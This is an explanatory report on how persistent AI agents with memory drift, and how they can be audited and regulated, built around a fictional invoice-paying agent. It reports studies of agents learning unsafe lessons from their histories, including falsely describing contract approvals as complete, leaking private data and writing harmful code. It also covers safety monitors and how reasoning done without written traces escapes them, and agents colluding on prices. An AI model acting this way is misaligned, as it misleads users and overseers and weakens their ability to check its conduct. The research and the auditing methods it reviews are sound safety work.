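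An agent that searches the raw record keeps every fact but often finds the wrong entry or an outdated one. Consolidation loses almost all of the facts. Its low rate of outdated answers in the last column is misleading, because an agent can't give an outdated answer about something it has forgotten entirely.

A stronger model prevents some of these errors but not others. At session 50, with the whole record in its context window, the older GPT-4o mini answered 8 percent of the factual questions correctly, while GPT-6 Luna answered 94 percent. With self-managed notes, they answered 19 and 87 percent. The stronger model had little or no advantage with search over the raw record (58 and 62 percent) or with consolidation (7 and 2 percent). No model can use a detail that the search fails to return or that an earlier rewrite deleted.

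In a longer experiment, GPT-6 Luna could usually find the current value of a fact that had changed many times, but even with a complete record it almost never counted the changes correctly. A deployer that needs a running total should therefore have a program calculate it.

Zhu and colleagues also tested what happens when a new model takes over an old memory store, switching the model that wrote the notes at session 30. When GPT-4o mini took over GPT-6 Luna's self-managed notes, the share of early facts that survived to session 50 was 18 percentage points lower than without the switch. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, it was 21 points higher. The results varied widely between histories, and the switch had little effect in most other memory systems. Still, the results suggest that upgrading to a better model puts stored knowledge at less risk than switching to a cheaper one.

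The histories are artificial, and Zhu and colleagues designed them to strain memory. Researchers can use them to find which errors a memory system is prone to, but not to predict how fast an agent in an accounts office would decline.

### When a summary leaves out a rule

When an agent's record outgrows its context window, the agent usually replaces the record with a shorter version, a step called *compaction*. The details it loses can include limits on its behavior.

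In earlier experiments, Zhu and colleagues tested an assistant that kept track of a user's budget and personal restrictions. The compaction prompt asked for a brief summary of the most important points. Across eight models, scores for how precisely the assistant retained those constraints ranged from 37 to 67 percent, but a check found almost no open violations at any stage. The assistant still discussed budgets in the expected way after losing the actual figures.

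Suppose the clerk has told the invoice agent never to pay into a new bank account before someone phones the supplier. In a long record, this instruction is one line among hundreds and may not have mattered for months. If a summary omits it, nothing seems to change until a supplier or a forger sends new account details, so a monitor that counts broken rules would find none before then. An agent can hardly follow a rule it no longer has, though the experiment shows only that constraints can vanish unnoticed, not that the assistant then misbehaved.

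A more careful compaction prompt, which told the model to preserve every amount, deadline, name and technical constraint word for word, gave mixed results. It raised the constraint score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 53 to 80 percent, but Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 57 to 40 percent. In a test about research papers, GPT-4o's retention score after 50 sessions was 73 percent with the careful prompt and 18 percent with the brief one. After 200 sessions, the scores were 12 and 6 percent. Careful wording evidently delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. A deployer can protect important rules better by putting them in the approved instructions, which the agent reloads every session and may not condense.

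### Copying whatever earned a good rating

An agent's conduct can change even when its memory works as intended. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that save their past actions and the feedback they received. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves similar cases and tends to repeat the actions that got good feedback. If customers gave high ratings whenever they got refunds, the agent may offer a refund to someone who only asked a question. Shao and colleagues call this kind of unintended change *misevolution*.

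In one study, 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance each paired a history of actions and ratings with a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the pattern in its history and told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models put past success ahead of the interests of the user or the company in more than 60 percent of cases, while no model did so in any case without the histories.

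*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 11 newer models, also with 40 cases. The table shows the share of unsafe responses. The averages give each model equal weight.

| | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average without a history | 48% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Average with a history | 81% | 89% | 64% | 32% |
| Average with a history and a safety warning | 54% | 80% | 55% | 24% |
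| GPT-5.2 with a history | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The effect persisted in most newer models, although almost half of the sales responses were unsafe even without a history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses, so a misleading history doesn't make every model unsafe. The experiment doesn't show why Sonnet differed.

Warning the agent helped only a little. Shao and colleagues told it to treat its memories as references and to decide independently, and the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. In the later experiment, a warning eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but made no difference in customer service, and with the warning, the unsafe rate in sales rose from 80 to 100 percent for two other models.

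In both experiments, the researchers wrote the histories to encourage a bad lesson. The results show how readily a model follows a misleading record, but not how often ordinary work would produce one. Shao and colleagues also let a history develop naturally. They ran a customer service agent through 100 simulated conversations and gave it ten test requests after every ten conversations. The agent's conduct was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, it had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The test was small, and the timing might have been different in another run, but it suggests that a single rewarded mistake can change an agent that has long behaved well.

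Lessons can weaken an agent's caution even if they have nothing to do with ratings or refunds. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, summarize useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. They then tested it on requests for harmful software. The agent refused 99.4 percent of these requests before it had the strategies and 54.4 percent afterwards. It produced the harmful software for 20.6 percent of requests, up from 0.6 percent. For the remaining 25 percent, it neither refused nor succeeded. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without examining whether it fits the new request.

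### When the agent writes its own rules

The invented histories do not show whether agents would draw unsafe lessons from ordinary work on their own. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a personal assistant that could rewrite parts of its own setup. The assistant works for a fictional user whose email, calendar, contacts, finances and health records fill 89 linked files.

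After each task, the assistant reflects on the feedback and may revise one of three kinds of writable state, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Controller files* contain the standing instructions it reads before every task. *Memory* includes the information it retains and its procedures for storing and retrieving that information. *Tools and skills* are procedures it can run again.

The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks, one for each combination of the three kinds of state, four areas of work and four types of harm. The types of harm are:

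- revealing more private information than a task requires
- carrying information or rules into a setting where they don't belong
- presenting guesses as facts
- skipping approvals and other safeguards

The assistant can learn during the first five tasks of a sequence. None of these tasks involves an unsafe request, but they create ordinary pressure to be faster, more thorough or more consistent. The assistant gets up to three attempts at each task and finds out how well it completed the work, but it never receives feedback on safety. The last five tasks are safety tests, each with a safe solution, and the assistant can no longer change its state during them. A paired agent with the same model takes the same tests without having learned anything.

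Das and colleagues ran the sequences with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, which gave 720 safety tests for each type of agent.

| | Agent without learning | Agent with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed | 257 (35.7%) | 340 (47.2%) |
| Safety failures | 0 (0%) | 316 (43.9%) |

Learning made the agents more capable in eight of the nine combinations of model and writable state. The exception was Kimi K2.5 with tools and skills. Its revisions worked badly outside the tasks it had written them for. Agents that revised tools and skills failed 55.8 percent of their safety tests, compared with 38.8 percent for controller files and 37.1 percent for memory. Kimi K2.5 had the highest failure rate, at 60.8 percent, followed by Grok 4.3 at 40.8 percent and GPT 5.6 Luna at 30 percent. The four types of harm were about equally common.

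The rules the agents wrote show how their behavior drifts. After some work on insurance forms, Grok 4.3 added a standing instruction to include full membership numbers in everything related to benefits. Later the user asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, and to give him the full picture. The agent's message included her bank account number and balance as well as her insurance details. In another sequence, Kimi K2.5 wrote that when a task needs approval, it should assume the standard limits on delegated authority. It then drafted an email to a supplier that described internal approvals for a $185,000 contract as complete. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request.

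Some of the tests pushed the agents toward these failures. The request for the dinner message, for example, asked for insurance numbers and banking details, so an agent could claim to have done what the user wanted. The paired agent still handled the same request safely, which suggests the learned rule made the difference.

### How much of the harm comes from learning

Das and colleagues were looking for failures, so their failure rate of 43.9 percent does not estimate how often a learning agent misbehaves in normal use. They started with 12 possible safety tests for each sequence and kept five that the agent without learning handled safely. A program then rewrote each test up to five times, searching for a version that the learning agent would fail and the agent without learning would pass. The table shows zero failures for the agent without learning because of how they chose the tests.

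The results for every version the program tried give a fairer comparison. In 3,435 attempts each, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32 percent) and the other agents 833 times (24 percent). Both agents failed in 591 cases, only the learning agent in 514, and only the other agent in 242. Learning thus added about eight percentage points to an already high failure rate, though in those 242 cases it went with safer behavior. The eight points may overstate the effect of learning, since the program was steering toward tests that only the learning agent would fail.

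Comparing the paired agents gives good evidence that learning contributed to the failures, but it doesn't show which note or tool was responsible. That would require a third agent identical to the learning agent except for that note or tool. Each agent could also change only one kind of state, whereas a real assistant might store a bad rule in its memory and then build a tool around it.

### Catching drift by reading the agent's reasoning

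Das and colleagues examined 480 records of the reasoning Kimi K2.5 wrote out before acting, and checked whether the agent dealt with each risk in them, such as an unsupported claim or a private detail. Agents with learning left 46.6 percent of risks unresolved, compared with 27.8 percent for agents without learning.

They then built a monitor to stop harmful outputs. A statistical classifier flags suspicious patterns in the reasoning, and another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, checks whether the agent's latest plan still contains the risk. On 192 records set aside for testing, the monitor caught 56 of the 79 harmful outputs (71 percent) and wrongly flagged 11 of the 113 safe ones (10 percent).

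The monitor caught about 90 percent of the harmful outputs that involved controller files or memory, but only 54.8 percent of those that involved tools and skills. An agent's reasoning can be innocent even when the tool it runs has a fault hidden in its code. The monitor is therefore weakest for the kind of learning that caused the most failures, so someone also has to inspect the tools and their output.

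False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary work than in this test, where 41 percent of the outputs were harmful. If only 1 percent were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 14 of every 15 alarms would be false. The invoice agent would trigger around four false alarms a day.

The monitor also needs access to the model's full reasoning, which some developers withhold. Grok 4.3's reasoning was encrypted, so Das and colleagues left it out. For GPT 5.6 Luna, they had only summaries, in which the share of unresolved risks was slightly lower for learning agents than for the others. A deployer who sees only such summaries could easily miss the change.

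### Whether rewards at work could change an agent's goals

In the experiments with notes and tools, the agent's goals may have stayed the same while its stored rules made it misbehave. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that the goals themselves could change. Besides goals spreading between agents through shared memory, it describes two ways this could happen.

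One argument is that a developer can choose its training examples and remove those that teach bad habits, but an agent that learns on the job gets its examples from the deployer's business and learns whatever helps it do well there. The post compares this to human work, where people who earn more by billing more hours can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. Similarly, a company that judges its invoice agent by how little it pays out might end up with an agent that invents reasons to delay payment.

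Some evidence that behavior drifts with experience comes from models that update their weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an experiment with four models that learned from their own conversations with simulated users. The models became more dishonest when they learned from conversations that biased users had rated highly than when they learned from those that normal users had rated highly. One training method reduced the gap but didn't remove it. Real users are more varied than simulated ones, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

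Behavior may drift even without bad feedback. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe as they trained on coding problems they had set themselves, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. This decline was gradual, unlike the sudden change in the customer service agent's conduct after one refund.

### How reflection could become lasting

The post's other argument is about what an agent concludes when it thinks about its goals. Suppose the furniture maker tells its agent to pay suppliers promptly and to protect the company's cash. When money is short, these instructions conflict, and the agent has to decide which matters more. It might settle on a broader principle, such as doing whatever is best for the company in the long run, and treat both instructions as special cases of it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this *value systematization*. Some people do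 something similar when they start from common moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care mainly about maximizing welfare.

A persistent agent can save such a conclusion and later apply it to cases nobody had in mind. The new principle could be an improvement, but it could also justify actions the company would never have approved, such as misleading a supplier to keep cash in the bank.

How likely this is depends on whether agents will question their goals as well as their methods. An agent can work out how to pay an invoice without asking whether paying invoices is worthwhile, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. But according to the post, planning often requires an agent to ask whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, and this habit could extend to larger goals. Conflicting instructions and unfamiliar situations would encourage such questioning. Developers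 might encourage it too, since Anthropic hopes, in its constitution for Claude, that the model will endorse its values after careful reflection.

*SEABench* contains a modest example of an agent saving its way of resolving a conflict. When records were incomplete, Kimi K2.5 had to choose between giving the user a finished document and admitting what it didn't know. It wrote a rule to present its reconstructions confidently and without disclaimers, and it later applied that rule to an email about a client workshop. The rule came from feedback on one type of task and is far from a new view of what the agent values. The experiment shows that an agent can make a bad compromise permanent, but there is still little evidence that agents revise their deeper goals this way.

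### What could keep an agent's conduct stable

The post suggests stronger *character training*, which teaches a model stable values and habits before deployment. If those values are deep enough, the model's reflection and the rewards it receives during its work might not override them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted misleading histories, which shows that a model can withstand this kind of pressure, although something other than character training could be the cause. For models that keep updating their weights, a developer could add a little character training before each new release, perhaps every day.

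A little safety training may not fully reverse this drift. Shao and colleagues gave one model some safety training after it had trained on problems it had generated itself. Its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before the self-training. The model was small and the safety training was light, so a large developer might do better.

Readable notes would also help, because people or other models could look for new rules and remove them before they cause harm. One commenter on the post adds that an agent's choices about what to remember may reveal its real values better than its outputs do, since they are harder to fake. That seems plausible unless the agent expects its notes to be read, in which case it might write them for the reviewer.

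Learning in deployment could even improve an agent's conduct. If the agent handles a new situation badly, a quick correction can have a lasting effect, as corrections did on performance at the simulated bank. It is less certain that correction works as well for conduct, and the post leaves open whether learning that improves an agent's skills would also improve its values.

The experiments on drift in conduct don't settle this, because their feedback mostly rewarded finished work or satisfied users. Das and colleagues withheld safety feedback so that it wouldn't influence the agents. A useful next experiment would repeat their sequences with feedback on safety as well as on results. At the furniture maker, a clerk would do the equivalent by thanking the agent for settling a dispute quickly but also telling it when it should have held the invoice.

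## Auditing an agent that changes after deployment

A clerk can correct the invoice agent only for the mistakes she notices, so someone also has to look for the rest. *Auditability* is how well an outsider can establish what an agent did, why, and what it is likely to do next. An auditor who tests an agent before it handles money is predicting that it will keep behaving as it did in the tests, while one who arrives after a wrong payment has to reconstruct how the agent came to make it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its own report, similarly divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

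### What a test before release can show

A test report on a model with frozen weights stays valid until the developer releases a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if the model keeps learning from its users, the report soon describes a version that is no longer in use.

The piece imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and then spends six months updating its weights from users' reactions. It talks to security researchers and learns about attacks it didn't know about when evaluators tested it. Users push back, often for legitimate reasons, when it refuses a request, and it learns that giving in usually pleases them. It may also learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions of a safety test and respond to them more cautiously. Ordinary learning can overwrite the training that taught CodeBot to refuse, even without an attacker.

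The Oxford piece covers weights but not memory, because a model that looks up a stored document is still the model that evaluators tested. The model is indeed the same, but a deployer relies on the agent, which is the model together with its notes. The agents in *SEABench* kept the same weights but still failed safety tests that paired agents without any learning passed.

An agent that fails a share *p* of its tasks will pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so an auditor who sees 3,000 passes and no failures can be fairly confident that the agent fails fewer than one task in a thousand. If the furniture maker uses fresh instances, it can run the 3,000 tests once, and the result applies to every copy that starts from the same model, instructions and files, as long as real invoices resemble the ones in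 the test. If it uses a persistent agent, the result applies only to the agent with the notes it had on the day of the test.

### Why a realistic memory is hard to fake

Evaluators could try to get around this by filling the agent's memory before they test it. They already automate much of their work. In Anthropic's tool Petri, one AI agent builds realistic situations and runs the tested model through them, and other models score the transcripts and pick out the most worrying ones for people to read. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Petri as an early example of developers and government testers sharing such a tool.

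*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* takes up an argument by Alex Mallen that the hard part of faking a memory store is reproducing the chains of cause and effect that form over months of work, not generating enough text. The invoice agent's October notes, for example, contain the surcharge line because the clerk answered a question in March, and the April payment relied on that line. After seeing a summer of payments without trouble, the clerk raised the agent's limit to €5,000, which affects what it does in the autumn. To fake this history, an evaluator would have to invent invoices, emails, ledger entries and bank records that agree with one another. If the agent looked up a payment mentioned in its notes and didn't find it in the ledger, it might work out that it was in a test.

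Testing with real memories would solve the problem, but they exist only after months of deployment, and only the deployer has them. They contain suppliers' bank details and customers' complaints, which a company may be unwilling or unable to send to a developer or a government institute. They also differ from one deployer to the next, so a toy importer can learn little from a clean result at the furniture maker. Persistence therefore moves much of the testing from the developer, who could test once for everybody, to companies that may never have tested a model before.

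Developers may keep testing agents with empty memories and hope that the results still hold after the agents have learned. The post expresses cautious optimism that this will be good enough for agents that learn through text, provided that learning can change them only to a limited extent from the tested version. That seems reasonable for an agent that collects facts about suppliers. It seems much less safe for one that can rewrite its own standing instructions and tools, as the agents in *SEABench* could.

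### What regular re-testing would cost

A deployer that has a real memory store can copy it, test the copy with a simulated bank, and then delete the copy. This also deals with a worry in the Oxford piece, that a model which learns continuously would learn from its tests how to pass them, because anything the copy learns is deleted with it.

The cost of testing depends on how rare a failure the deployer wants to rule out. In the ServiceNow experiment, a task cost $0.44 with memory. At that price, 3,000 tests cost $1,320, and running them every month costs $15,840 a year. The invoice agent handles about 10,000 invoices a year. If memory saved $0.34 on each, as it did per task on ServiceNow, it would save $3,400 a year in computing. Monthly testing would cost more than four times that, not counting the cost of investigating failures. Running 300 tests a month would cost only $1,584 a year,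 but a clean result would then rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent. These estimates apply another platform's prices to invoices and leave out the value of errors that memory prevents. Still, they suggest that a small deployer can't afford to repeat a thorough test very often.

Sharing helps. Ten agents that read the same store need one round of tests between them, while ten with separate stores need ten.

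A monthly schedule also leaves gaps. The invoice agent pays more than 800 invoices between one test and the next, and the customer service agent that Shao and colleagues studied changed abruptly after a single rewarded refund. Testing when something important changes would make more sense. A new phone number for a supplier could go through without any test, while a new rule about when to pay would trigger tests of payments. The Oxford piece similarly suggests re-testing a model automatically once its weights have moved too far from the version that evaluators approved, but it acknowledges that nobody has fully developed the idea. Distance is hard to measure in text as well, since removing the five words "until the end of September" from a note changes what the agent pays all winter.

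The same piece expresses the hope that researchers will eventually check a model's internal workings as it learns. If they knew which fifty internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could confirm after every update that those features were still in place, and might notice them weakening before the model's behavior changed. Existing methods describe a fixed model, so researchers would first need ways to track features through an update. Checking only the weights would also miss a bad note that the agent had saved.

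### Tracing a payment to an old note

In October, the haulier bills €1,018 for a job ordered at €1,000, and the agent pays, although the surcharge clause has expired. An auditor who has only the invoice, the order and the bank statement can see that the payment was wrong but not why the agent made it. To trace the error back to March, the auditor needs to know which notes the agent opened before paying and how each was worded at the time. The auditor also needs the record of the session in which the agent wrote the surcharge line, the clerk's message that prompted it, and the versions of the model and instructions in use on both dates.

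Ding and colleagues name six properties that a memory entry should have besides its content. The agent's actual note, "fuel surcharge up to 2 percent, approved, pay," has hardly any of them.

| Property | Question | What the haulier note should have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what permits this entry to influence an action? | The clerk, until the end of September |
| Scope | For which people, tasks, tools and period does it apply? | Fuel surcharges on this haulier's invoices |
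| Mutability | Can anyone revise or replace it, and does it expire? | Expires on September 30 unless the clerk extends it |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, when, and how has it changed since? | The clerk's reply in March, shortened by the agent |
| Recoverability | Which decisions rest on it, and can the company repair them? | A list of the payments that relied on it |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | A policy that tells the agent to pay |

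The properties depend on one another. An entry that can trigger a payment needs clearer authority and a better record of its origin than one that only informs the agent. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 160 deal with mutability but only 72 with authority. Authority also seems weak in practice. Ding and colleagues cite an audit by Dash and colleagues of 2,050 memory entries from real use, which found that the system had created 96 percent of them without the user's authorization.

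An agent keeps rewriting and reusing its notes, so recording the properties once is not enough. Ding and colleagues therefore add five invariants, rules that should hold through every change. A fresh instance satisfies all five automatically because it forgets everything.

*Authority monotonicity* means that an entry can influence an action only while someone's current permission covers it. Permission can shrink over time but must not quietly grow back. The October payment broke this rule because the clerk's approval had expired.

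*Scope non-expansion* means no change may silently widen where an entry applies. The agent would break it by turning the haulier's note into a rule that all hauliers may bill 2 percent over the order.

*Provenance preservation* allows an agent to shorten an entry as long as enough of its history remains for someone to check it. A link to the clerk's message would have been enough here, because anyone who followed it would have found the end date.

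*Deletion propagation* means that deleting an entry also removes whatever the agent derived from it.

*Rollback traceability* means keeping a link from every action to the entries that justified it. When the clerk discovers the bad note, she can list every payment that relied on it and ask the haulier for the money back, without checking all the autumn's invoices.

Even complete records show only that the agent read the surcharge line before it paid the October invoice, which was 1.8 percent over the order. It might have paid without the line. To find out, the auditor can rerun the invoice on copies of the agent with and without the line, several times each because models vary between runs. If the copies with the line pay and the others ask the clerk, the line was the cause. The test requires the store as it was in October and the same model, which the vendor may have retired.

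### A pilot test of what memory systems record

Most memory evaluations test whether an agent can recall a fact. Ding and colleagues designed the Always-On Evaluation Protocol to test whether a memory system also keeps track of permissions, origins, conflicts and deletions. In one episode, a user saves billing information, the system restarts and repeats the same entry, a colleague proposes different information, and the user then asks for deletion. The researchers feed these events to the system one at a time, then ask it neutral questions. A program uses the answers to determine whether the system followed the rules, without relying on the system's own account of its behavior.

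The protocol scores duties and prohibitions separately. Duties include recording a deletion, blocking a task whose permission has lapsed, and reporting that two people disagree. Prohibitions include revealing a deleted value. A single score would make a system with no memory look better than it is, because such a system avoids revealing deleted values simply by storing nothing.

The pilot used nine patterns of events. The memory systems all relied on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer the questions.

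| System | Duties fulfilled | Prohibitions respected |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies the protocol's rules directly | 15 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| No memory | 0 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| Most recent entries from the raw record | 7 of 15 | 40 of 41 |
| Whole raw record in the context window | 7 of 15 | 40 of 41 |
| Search over the raw record | 7 of 15 | 40 of 41 |
| Extracted facts, in the style of Mem0 | 4 of 15 | 38 of 41 |
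| Mem0 | 3 of 15 | 36 of 41 |

The three systems that kept the raw record usually identified deleted values and suspect instructions, since the text makes those clear. They failed to report which permission was currently in force, block actions that relied on an old permission, or log that an action needed undoing. All three ways of finding the right text gave the same score, so finding it didn't help. Mem0 did worse, apparently because it reduces each event to a short fact and drops the details about permission and origin. It also revealed a billing address that the user had deleted.

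The perfect score in the first row shows only that the duties can be fulfilled, since Ding and colleagues wrote that program to follow their own rules. The other scores may reflect the limits of small models more than those of memory. Three more models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, scored 4 or 7 on duties with the whole record in view. A much stronger model might do better, though there is some reason to doubt that strength alone would be enough. The protocol numbers each change of permission, and in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, even GPT-6 Luna almost never counted changes correctly from a complete record. The obvious next experiment, which Ding and colleagues have yet to run, is to add the missing fields to a system like Mem0 and see how far its score rises.

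### Springdrift's append-only record

At least one working system already keeps many of these records. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software for running a single agent over weeks or months. Its memory consists of ten *append-only* stores, meaning that in normal operation the software adds entries without changing or deleting old ones. If the clerk corrected the surcharge note, the software would add a new entry, and an auditor could still find the wording from March. The software would work out the current version by replaying the entries in order.

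Another log groups the agent's activity into cycles, each made up of one input and everything the agent does in response. It records every language model call, tool use, safety check decision and task handed to a helper. The entries form a tree, so an auditor can trace a payment back to the message that triggered it. The software also saves the agent's whole state every five minutes with Git, a program for tracking versions of files, so an auditor can list what changed between any two saves. A separate program reads all of this without access to the running agent.

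Springdrift halves its confidence in a fact every 30 days. The stored figure never changes, and the software applies the discount each time the agent reads the fact. By mid-October, a surcharge note from mid-March would have less than 1 percent of its original weight, which might have prevented the overpayment. An end date on the note would have been more useful, because the discount would already have cut its weight to below 2 percent in mid-September, when the surcharge was still valid.

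Brady tested the system in one 23-day deployment with one operator. The agent was in use on 19 of those days and produced 24,035 entries in its action log and 41 megabytes of data in total. Storing everything is therefore easy, but at ten seconds per entry, a person would need three and a half hours to read the log from an average day of use. To show that an audit was possible, Brady reconstructed a single 56-second cycle, with six model calls and five tool uses, entirely from the logs. Brady didn't measure how often an auditor would find the true cause of a mistake or compare the system with a simpler one.

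Even a complete, append-only log can mislead an auditor, because it preserves whatever the software writes, including a wrong label for where something came from. In one incident, a tool allowed helper agents to put text into the main agent's input, where it looked like a message from the operator. The agent's records therefore listed it as normal user input, and an auditor who trusted them would have held the operator responsible for a helper's instructions. According to Brady, the agent worked out what was happening from odd patterns in its conversations.

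### Written reasoning as evidence

The reasoning a model writes out before acting is often the most direct evidence of why it acted, but that evidence is getting weaker. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of models before their release, that several properties that let monitors catch bad behavior are weakening. The research behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

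One change is that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Deciding whether to pay a surcharge takes much less thought, so an agent could do it without leaving a written trace of its reasons.

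This affects fresh instances too, but an auditor who has a fresh instance's starting files and current task has everything that could have influenced it. With a persistent agent, a passing mention in its reasoning might be the only link between the October payment and the note from March. A deployer shouldn't count on the agent to mention the notes it uses, so the software that opens the files should log each one.

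Memory that people can't read would make a changing agent even harder to audit. According to the post on continual learning, an agent that could read and write such memory without producing text could reason at any length without being observed, and monitors that depend on written reasoning might then stop working.

### What an auditor gains from a lasting agent

Persistence also gives an auditor more evidence. If the notes are in plain language, a monitor can check what the agent believes as well as what it is doing. According to the post, agents with a good memory of their past actions should also explain them better, provided they are honest. A model's earlier reasoning often drops out of its context window, so it may no longer have the facts when asked to explain a decision. These are real advantages, but much of what an auditor finds in the notes is risk that a fresh instance wouldn't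 have had.

A persistent agent's track record is another advantage, though it is easy to overrate. After a year, the furniture maker can check 10,000 invoices to see how often the agent was wrong, how it treated suppliers in disputes, and whether it improved after a correction. But 10,000 fresh instances leave a record of the same length. Because they all start identical, the furniture maker can pool their results, which are a better guide to the next invoice than the history of an agent whose notes have changed. A good record can also lead people to relax controls, as the clerk did when she raised the payment limit. The persistent agent's history is more useful for questions about the agent itself, such as whether it keeps its promises over several months or repeats a mistake after someone has pointed it out.

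The case for persistence is stronger on identity. Singapore AISI wants every agent to have a verifiable identity, so that others can check whom they are dealing with, trace an action to the agent responsible and step in when something goes wrong. That is difficult when software creates, copies and destroys thousands of short-lived agents, which need temporary credentials because permanent ones are impractical. Suppose a timber supplier gets a promise from one instance, a denial from another and a late payment from a third. By the time the supplier complains, all three instances are gone, and none had any information about the others.

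A company can fix much of this without using long-lived agents. It can give a role, such as "accounts payable agent", a lasting identity, issue each instance a temporary credential tied to that role, and name a person responsible for it. Long-lived agents create their own identity problem because they can outlast the session in which a user authorized them. Singapore AISI recommends clear policies on whether their credentials then expire, pass to someone else or need new approval.

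### How rules treat systems that learn after approval

Regulators have long approved products that stay the same. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses products that change, mainly in its rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. These rules probably wouldn't cover an agent that only pays suppliers, but they would cover one that ranks job applicants.

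Article 12, which Singapore AISI quotes, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months can be too short for a persistent agent. The clerk explained the surcharge in March and the agent first overpaid in October, so a company that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the record of the explanation by then.

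Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring agent might recommend graduates of one university, note that managers hired them, and then recommend even more of them.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. It's unclear from the text whether an agent "continues to learn" when its weights stay fixed and only its notes grow.

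The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most of these obligations. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A deployer should check which date now applies to its system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same idea in more detail to medical devices that use AI. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The plan should also state whether the changes will be automatic,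 and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals. Devices that adapt to each hospital raise the same difficulty as agents that build their own notes at each company, because one test no longer covers every copy.

Singapore AISI's report has no legal force, but it is more specific about agents. It defines auditability as the ability of authorized parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during the work and afterwards. Its list of what to log includes the plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions, which an auditor would need to trace the October payment. Singapore AISI also asks deployers to protect the logs against tampering, and warns that logs can contain sensitive data, which can make them a target. It says approval can't be a single decision because agents need further assessment for as long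 as they operate.

A company could approve in advance the kinds of lessons its agent may learn, even though it can't foresee each one. The furniture maker could let its agent record delivery times and contact names freely, but accept a new surcharge only with an end date and a link to the clerk's message. The agent would not be able to add bank accounts or change the payment limit. An auditor could then test the agent with the worst notes these rules allow, without having to guess everything it might learn in a year.

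## Collusion and the spread of bad behavior between agents

The invoice agent also deals with other agents, which may include suppliers' agents that send quotes and bills and a second agent that checks payments for the furniture maker. Agents *collude* when they act together against the interests of the public or of those they work for. Two agents that meet only once have little reason to risk colluding, since either can betray the other and lose nothing afterwards. If they deal with each other every month, an agent that betrays the other now can suffer for it later.

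### Why collusion needs a future

Suppose two hauliers use agents to quote for the furniture maker's deliveries each month. If both quote a high price, they split the work and each earns €600. If one undercuts the other, it takes nearly all the work and earns €1,000 that month. The other stops cooperating, so both quote competitive prices from then on and each earns €200 a month.

In units of €100, the payoff from betraying once is *D* = 10, the payoff from colluding is *C* = 6, and the payoff after a breakdown is *P* = 2. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of one euro in the next round. It is below 1 if the hauliers are impatient or if the contract might end. An agent that colludes in every round can expect

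*C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + … = *C*/(1 − δ)

An agent that betrays its partner gets *D* once and *P* in every later round:

*D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ)

Colluding pays at least as well if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*)

For the hauliers, the right-hand side is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. If their discount factor is 0.9, colluding is worth 60 to each of them and betrayal only 28, so neither has a reason to undercut the other.

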